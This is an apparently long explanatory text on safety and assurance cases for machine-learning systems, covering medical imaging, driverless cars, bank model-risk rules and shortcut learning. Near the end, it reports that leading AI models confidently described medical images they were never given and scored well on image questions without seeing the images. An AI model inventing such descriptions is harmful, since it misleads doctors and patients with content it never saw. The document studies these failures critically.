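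Suppose a hospital is considering software that examines chest X-rays from its emergency department and moves any that seem to show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every image, so the main danger is delay. If the software misses a collapsed lung, every image it flags afterwards goes ahead of that patient's. Twenty flagged images at five minutes each would add 100 minutes to the wait.

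The hospital's main claim might be that, in its own emergency department, the software gets images of collapsed lungs read sooner without dangerously delaying anyone else. Four smaller claims support it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds most collapsed lungs | It flagged 900 of 1,000 confirmed cases in the hospital's records | Next year's patients may differ from past ones |
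| It relies on findings in the lungs | It did equally well at a second hospital, and heat maps highlight the collapsed area | It may be recognising chest drains |
| A missed patient won't wait too long | Radiologists must read every image within an hour, flagged or not | They may break the rule on busy nights |
| The hospital will notice if the software gets worse | Staff compare its flags with radiologists' reports every month | The vendor may update it between checks |

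The case includes the second claim because all the test results come from past patients. Detection is likely to stay at 90 percent for new patients only if the software responds to the disease itself.

A reviewer who has worked on a ward might raise the doubt about chest drains. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by passing a tube through the chest wall to let the trapped air out, and then take another X-ray to check the result. Many of the 1,000 images will therefore show patients who already have a tube, and a model could score well by learning to spot the tube. But the hospital most wants to find untreated patients, who don't have one.

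Neither piece of evidence for the claim removes this doubt, because the second hospital also uses drains, and a drain lies in the part of the chest that the heat maps highlight. So the hospital divides its images into two groups.

| | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| No drain | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software misses four in ten untreated patients, the ones who most need it. That disproves the first claim for these patients, whatever the cause. It doesn't quite prove that the software relies on drains, since untreated collapses might be smaller and harder to see. The hospital could test this by comparing collapses of similar size, or by digitally erasing the drains and running the images again. If the software stops flagging the same lungs once the drains are erased, the second claim is false.

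The hospital can then reject the software or ask the vendor to retrain it on untreated patients. It could also narrow the main claim to patients who already have drains, which might make the claim true but would leave the software of little use. Whatever the hospital decides, the doubt stays in the document, so whoever assesses the next version knows to divide the images the same way.

A small hospital might not be able to settle the question. If it had only ten images without a drain and the software flagged six of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The hospital should then record in the case that the answer is unknown.

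### Building the evidence during development

In the example the hospital assembles its case after the vendor has finished the software. By then some evidence is hard to recover, such as whether the developers had seen the test images. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore set out a method for producing evidence as the work proceeds. They developed it at the University of York, and it combines a process with reusable templates for the argument. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that developers carry out its six stages alongside the building of the model. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the stages go roughly like this:

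1. **Scoping.** Engineers state what the whole car must do to be safe, where it will drive, and which part of the job falls to the learned model. The model recognises pedestrians, for instance, and other software applies the brakes.
2. **Requirements.** They turn that part into measurable targets, such as the share of pedestrians the model must detect at 50 metres, and how far performance may drop in rain or at dusk.
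3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and log their choices, including why they preferred one type of model to another.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen. They may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
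6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car, test the two together, and plan for the model's errors and for conditions that break their assumptions.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes the safety requirements in AMLAS as always based on performance and robustness. A team could therefore follow the method without ever asking directly what its model relies on. The makers of the X-ray software would find the chest drain problem at the second stage if they set a separate target for untreated patients, but with one target for all collapsed lungs, the software could pass verification with its score of 90 percent. AMLAS helps a team organise what it knows about the task, but somebody must already know about the drains to set the separate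 target.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, and the templates set out the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that links each claim to the claims and evidence below it. The project published its complete case for others to inspect and reuse. But the system runs only in a simulator, under a deliberately small range of conditions, so the case is no evidence that the same model would be safe on a street. The 34 documents needed for one component in such a simple setting also give some idea of how much work a case takes.

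### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

The best-known standard for a whole driverless vehicle is UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and independent assessment. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no minimum number of miles driven and no acceptable crash rate.

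UL 4600, which is voluntary in the US, also requires companies to attach measurements to their claims and keep measuring after release. Suppose a safety case claims that a car recognises closed freeway lanes. Each time a car drives into one, it counts against the claim, even if nobody is hurt. Waymo's closed-lane incidents this autumn would have been strong evidence against such a claim.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. Ministers must frame the principles so that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads will become safer overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

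The Act's standard is harder to meet than the human average used in most crash comparisons. It is also harder to measure, because police records don't distinguish careful drivers from careless ones. A company will need both its crash rate and an argument about what a careful driver would have done in particular situations. The Act supports outside challenge by making it an offence for the company responsible for a vehicle to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they request. It also requires the government to monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it every year.

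United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve vehicles, have also moved toward requiring a documented safety case. The first rule for automated driving, agreed in 2020, covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and required manufacturers to submit their safety documentation for audit. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft rule for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and report problems after release. The working party sent the draft to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote scheduled for June 2026.

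### How bank supervisors do it

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to document why a model is fit for use and to have someone independent challenge the reasoning, though they rarely use the term "assurance case". The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to replace guidance from 2011.

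Under SR 26-2, validating a model starts with its conceptual soundness. Reviewers assess the design, assumptions, judgements and choice of data, and document what they find. For the points score, they might ask why it ignores savings, or whether any of the loans used to build it came from a recession.

Older statistical models in banking often rest on an economic theory that a reviewer can examine, but a model that learned its patterns from 500 inputs usually has no such theory behind it. For such models, the guidance accepts that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a theory. This is sensible, but the substitutes are weaker. Two models that learned from the same flawed records can agree closely and both be wrong, and interpretability measures are useful only as far as they are accurate.

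Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicts that 26.9 percent of a group of borrowers will default and 40 percent do, the bank has to find out why and may need to rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Neither provides evidence about applicants the bank refused, so reviewers rely more on conceptual soundness for those cases.

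The guidance also describes "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. The challengers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get them fixed. For example, a validator whose manager earns a bonus on new loans may find a fault and not report it.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing outputs, because both are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's companion bulletin, said the agencies planned to ask for information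 about banks' use of these systems.

An opinion article, American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, supported the exclusion itself because the old rules suited language models badly. But it warned that if nothing replaced those rules, examiners would still ask what a bank's effective challenge was, and banks would have to guess at a good answer.

In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "super intelligence", taken from a recent executive order, for the same technology previously called AI. The framework has sixteen components in six groups. One group, assurance, covers testing, documentation, suppliers, and internal audit and independent challenge.

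Examiners are to judge a system by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The same monitoring would suit the X-ray software, whose worst fault did not show in its average performance.

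The framework still sets no requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners now have topics to raise, but neither they nor the banks have a standard for an adequate answer.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has gone further with *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers and trust companies. It covers AI and doesn't exclude generative or agentic systems. Under the guideline, someone independent of the developers should review each model that carries a real risk and check whether people can explain its workings well enough for its intended use. How much explanation is enough depends on such things as the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. In a letter about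 the final text, OSFI says it added guidance on explanation because respondents to its consultation asked for more.

OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the guideline says that the guideline prohibits no type of model. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the model's stakeholders justify using it anyway. The second route looks too easy, because the guideline counts the model's owner, developer and users among the model's stakeholders, so the people who most want the model may write the justification.

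### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that under rules like these, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which brings stricter demands for explanation, so the demands fall hardest on the models least able to meet them. To address this, they propose in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that supervisors first have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in a range of scenarios. This is close to Rudin's proposed reporting rule for opaque models.

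Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of their standard for explanation, provided it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards, which might include frequent tests (sometimes by third parties) of whether the model gives consistent results, human monitoring of its outputs, and a circuit breaker that stops it automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

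Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank gains when such a model makes its loans look safe. They suggest allowing opaque models only for some kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. The Basel III rules already set a floor of 72.5 percent for banks' own models. For example, if the standard method rates a bank's risky assets at $100 billion and the bank's model rates them at $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. A floor of 85 percent for opaque models would raise that to $85 billion. The bank could still benefit from a better model, but the floor would limit the damage from a badly wrong one.

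A floor is an attractive safeguard because it works without anyone understanding the model, but it has no obvious equivalent for a refused loan or a missed diagnosis. The other safeguards are best at catching models that behave erratically. A model that marks down the same group of applicants every day is consistent, so it won't trip a circuit breaker. To find that fault, the bank has to compare outcomes between groups and examine what the model relies on, and the waiver relaxes the second check.

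### What hospitals can ask of vendors

A hospital writing an assurance case for a model it bought needs facts that only the developer has. Many models in American hospitals, such as sepsis alerts and scores for the risk of early readmission, come inside the electronic health record software. Since January 2025, federally certified record software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it. These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

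Both duties end on 28 December 2026, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an article about AI in health systems. In December 2025, the federal health technology office, ONC, proposed removing them as part of a wide deregulation. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule, which came in October, stopped well short of that proposal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that ONC still cut the documentation duty.

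ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule itself, presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and increase competition. On the 31 facts, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination.

ONC is probably right about clinicians. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. Those staff would write or review an assurance case. The FDA's review of medical devices can't fully replace the duty either, because it doesn't cover many of these tools.

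Hospitals can still demand the same facts by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again at each update. A large hospital group may well succeed, but a small rural hospital with only one practical choice of record system has less bargaining power. Under the old rule, it got the facts without bargaining.

The same article describes what outside checking can uncover. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, which showed that in the first three months officials had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies without telling the public. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

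In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the figure to 84 percent. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58 percent. Some of these may have been difficult cases that the software was right to pass on, so this isn't an error rate. But the companies are paid partly from savings on denied care, and without these records outsiders couldn't have asked whether that affected the software.

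### Cases written to persuade

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people working on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without having read the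 reports.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and find some. She thought they should instead try to show that it is unsafe, much as Dstl advises. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because developers can easily produce charts and heat maps that look like evidence. They can also have a language model draft the argument, so a well-written case is no longer a sign that somebody thought hard about it.

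Defenders reply first that a case needs independent review. The Nimrod's case nominally had that, so independence isn't enough unless the reviewers do the work and can stop the project. SR 26-2 sets roughly the same conditions for effective challenge. American banks may get less outside challenge, however. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports risk managers' warning that the US is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors generally check whether a bank's process for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it, without repeating the validation. An auditor could therefore approve a well-run process that had missed a flaw like the chest drains.

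The second reply is that a case should record doubts as well as support. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method in which confidence grows only as engineers eliminate reasons for doubt. If a team has identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, it writes its confidence as

*i* | *n*

If the hospital with the X-ray software resolved all of its four doubts except the one about chest drains, its confidence would be 3 | 4. The remaining doubt is the one that would defeat the case, so this figure does not mean there is a 75 percent probability that the software is safe. A team could also improve its figure by adding trivial doubts and dismissing them. The list of remaining doubts is more useful than the count because a reviewer can see which doubts the developers have not answered and add any they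 missed.

Recording doubts did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod, however. BAE Systems had marked many hazards as open in its own documents, but the aircraft kept flying. A recorded doubt protects people only if someone has to resolve it, or openly accept the risk, before the system goes into use. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand, so that the people responsible would read them.

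He also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. This supports the method, but it concerns only one aircraft, and he reached that conclusion after investigators knew where the fire had started. Leveson complained that hardly anyone had measured whether safety cases make systems safer.

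## Does testing catch models that are right for the wrong reasons?

A model that relies on a shortcut will pass a test if the shortcut works as well on the test cases as it did in training. Developers usually test on a random part of their data, so the test cases come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training cases and contain the same shortcuts. Anyone who relies on test results therefore needs to know where the test cases came from.

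### How a hospital's mark can predict disease

Many studies of medical models report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which the 1990s pneumonia project also used. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, counting a tie as half.

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest scans. Disease appears in 30 percent of hospital A's scans and 2 percent of hospital B's. Each hospital prints its own mark on its scans. A model ignores the lungs and gives every scan with A's mark a high score and every scan with B's mark a low one. The pooled data contain 320 diseased scans and 1,680 healthy ones, so there are 537,600 possible pairs of one diseased scan and one healthy scan.

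| Diseased scan from | Healthy scan from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Right | 294,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie | 105,000 |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie | 9,800 |
| B | A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong | 0 |

AUC = 408,800 / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing. A doctor at hospital A could not use the score to tell patients apart, even though the pooled AUC suggests a moderately useful model.

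### Pneumonia scans from three hospital systems

Real hospitals can differ even more. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled images for pneumonia by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained a neural network on both sets and also tested it on images from Indiana.

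| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 came mainly from a pooled score that was too high, rather than from a good model failing at a new hospital. Scoring each hospital separately would have shown this without any new data.

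Zech and colleagues checked whether the difference in disease rates was responsible. They built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5 percent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network was using the hospital as a clue.

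Testing each hospital separately can still miss a shortcut inside one of them. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with perfect accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department, which used another manufacturer's scanners. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). If we count pairs as above, predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51, so this shortcut can't have helped much. It would matter more in a hospital that kept one scanner for its sickest patients.

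### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had typically taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources as a perfect shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites and negative ones from a collection of 112,120 at NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

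Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the left-right markers, which looked different in the two sources. To check, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold (e^13.85) for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 (e^5.63) for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

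Developers could have discovered the problem before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, it can find only the properties that somebody has thought to look for.

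DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of the datasets they used. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a network that used sex as a clue would appear to work in both.

These networks probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

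### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also pass every test of its predictions while predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

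The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The software automatically identified patients for the programme once they reached a certain score. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The software had learned this difference in spending and scored Black patients as if they needed less care.

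More tests of the software's cost predictions would not have revealed the fault, because those predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses. The hospital already had this information, so it or the vendor could have made the comparison before the software went into use. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

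### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. But *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

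Part of the difference came from the definition of the disease. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which a researcher called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by relying on those orders, but its predictions are then useless as warnings.

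The Michigan team therefore left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic could have exposed the weakness before release by leaving out those scores too, using a clinical definition of sepsis, and testing at several hospitals. Testing at one hospital would not have been enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this model have produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

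Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same encounters. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first seemed to suspect sepsis.

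That is a large improvement, but the score at which the model caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied its alert threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

The model's alerts may also have improved its own results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the new version arrived, which suggests any such effect was small.

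Finding a fault doesn't ensure that hospitals act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### Two driverless car crashes

An automated vehicle's wrong decision may come from what its software perceived, from a rule for responding to it, or from the company's choices about both. Two official investigations show how hard it can be to separate these causes.

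In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule meant to prevent needless emergency braking then delayed its response by one second.

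Perception was partly at fault, since the software never consistently classified what it detected. But engineers had also decided that the software should discard the object's earlier positions and delay braking, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators.

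A staged test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road would probably have exposed the software's faults. Reviewers could also have found the one-second delay by reading the design alone.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over after a minor side collision is reasonable, so the immediate fault was in perception, but the rule for pulling over also lacked an adequate safeguard against someone being under the car. Cruise recalled the software and told federal regulators that it could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should stay still.

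A staged crash with a dummy under the car could have revealed this, but fleet statistics would probably not have, because the situation is so rare. No test of the software could have revealed how Cruise would behave afterwards. California suspended its driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay federal road safety regulators $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false one.

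### Equal scores and different behaviour

The hospital and COVID-19 studies tested particular networks, but a developer who trains the same network again may get one that behaves differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in use.

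A small example shows how this happens. Let *s* be 1 if a scan shows a sign of disease in the lungs and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be 1 if the scan carries a certain mark. A model computes

*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

If the sign and the mark always appear together, the result equals *s* for any value of *w*. No test on such scans can distinguish a model that uses only the lungs (*w* = 1) from one that uses only the mark (*w* = 0). At a hospital that doesn't use the mark, the first model still works, but the second never detects disease.

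D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies had nearly equal scores on ordinary tests. But copies that graded diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, and copies that identified skin conditions differed more on some skin types. A retrained model with the same overall score may therefore do worse than before on a new camera or some skin types, so the developer has to test those cases again.

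More recent work supports the concern about ordinary test scores. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of stopping networks from relying on shortcuts, such as using a patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs. When they examined the networks' internal representations, they found differences between the methods that did not show up in accuracy scores.

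Larger models can also be right for the wrong reasons. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that foundation models for examining tissue samples record which scanner or laboratory produced an image, and that this can seriously reduce the accuracy of diagnoses.

### Answering questions about missing images

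General-purpose AI models now answer questions about medical images, and developers often test them with multiple-choice exams. Researchers can remove the images and see how much the score falls. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, and GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from *JAMA*.

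A model can sometimes legitimately answer a question about a medical image without seeing the image, because the patient's age and symptoms can point to the diagnosis. Researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent of these right with the image and 37.7 percent without it, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It may have memorized some questions from the internet or used clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image dropped to 20 percent.

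When GPT-5 did have images, it evidently used many of them. In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, which the researchers take as evidence of brittle associations. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most about 17 percent. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read than the originals.

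*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with images. That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80 percent with images and 60 percent without them on five-option questions keeps 75 percent of its accuracy but only two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

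The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray exam, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same exam, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Because this model cannot process images, a high score on that exam is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without supplying them, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. If an upload fails in a clinic, the doctor may get a convincing description of an X-ray that the model never received.

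Better exams can remove some of the clues. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a group of openly available models averaged 62.6 percent with images and 54.0 percent with the text alone. Correct answers were sometimes noticeably longer than the wrong ones, and editing the options to remove this clue lowered scores by 6.6 percentage points. The researchers then assembled 1,000 questions on which models scored only 5.2 percent with the text alone.

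That is far below chance, probably because the researchers chose questions partly by how much each depended on the image, which would remove many that models could guess. Later models may still find new clues, and Wang and colleagues describe the exam as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

A test can still be hard to interpret after clues to its answers are removed. *NeuroQA* (2026) presents questions about brain scans, with balanced answers and fewer predictable patterns. A model answering without the scans still scored 49.4 percent, where chance was 39.5 percent. Clinicians averaged 48.9 percent on a sample of 100 questions, so a model could match them without seeing a scan.

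### Are these just failures of poor testing?

People who favour proven results can reply that better tests found nearly all of these faults. Zech and colleagues only had to separate the data by hospital, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with illnesses already on record. The sepsis model failed once researchers counted only its early warnings. A randomised trial can also detect harm to patients, if the harm is common enough, even when nobody knows which shortcut caused it. On this view, hospitals should demand better tests, and looking inside the model is optional.

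This is largely right about the medical cases, though many of the tests came late. Hospitals were already using the cost software and the sepsis model when outsiders found their faults. Requiring tests at new sites, on important patient groups and against outcomes that matter would probably prevent many such failures.

Testing a model at ten more hospitals might not reveal a shortcut that works everywhere, such as detecting collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains used to treat them. Zech and colleagues mention this risk.

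Testers need some idea of what to look for, because testing every possible group is impractical. Ten yes-or-no facts about patients, taken two at a time, define 180 groups, such as women with asthma. If a hospital checks each group with a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it should expect about nine false alarms from a model with no faults. Many of the groups will also be too small to give a clear answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that when very few test cases lack the shortcut, developers can't reliably tell which version of a model is better.

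Inspecting a model can narrow the search for faulty reasoning. Heat maps suggested which part of the COVID-19 scans to alter, and a readable model let researchers see the asthma rule. But it took a further test to check what the heat maps suggested, and medical knowledge to judge the asthma rule.

Delzer and Bender also compared ways of correcting networks that relied on shortcuts. Methods that used explanations of the networks' decisions generally worked better than those that didn't. But an automated tool for finding the affected groups performed poorly when the shortcut was complex or the groups were very unequal in size. The results are encouraging for repairing known shortcuts, but discovering one that nobody suspects is harder.

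### How to measure what inspection adds

In a fair comparison, two groups of reviewers would get the same models and equal time and money. The organisers would plant shortcuts in some models and leave others clean. One group could run any test it liked, including tests on new hospitals and altered images. The other could run the same tests and also examine the models' inner workings and explanations. Some of the planted shortcuts would have to work at every hospital in the test data, because external testing is most likely to miss those.

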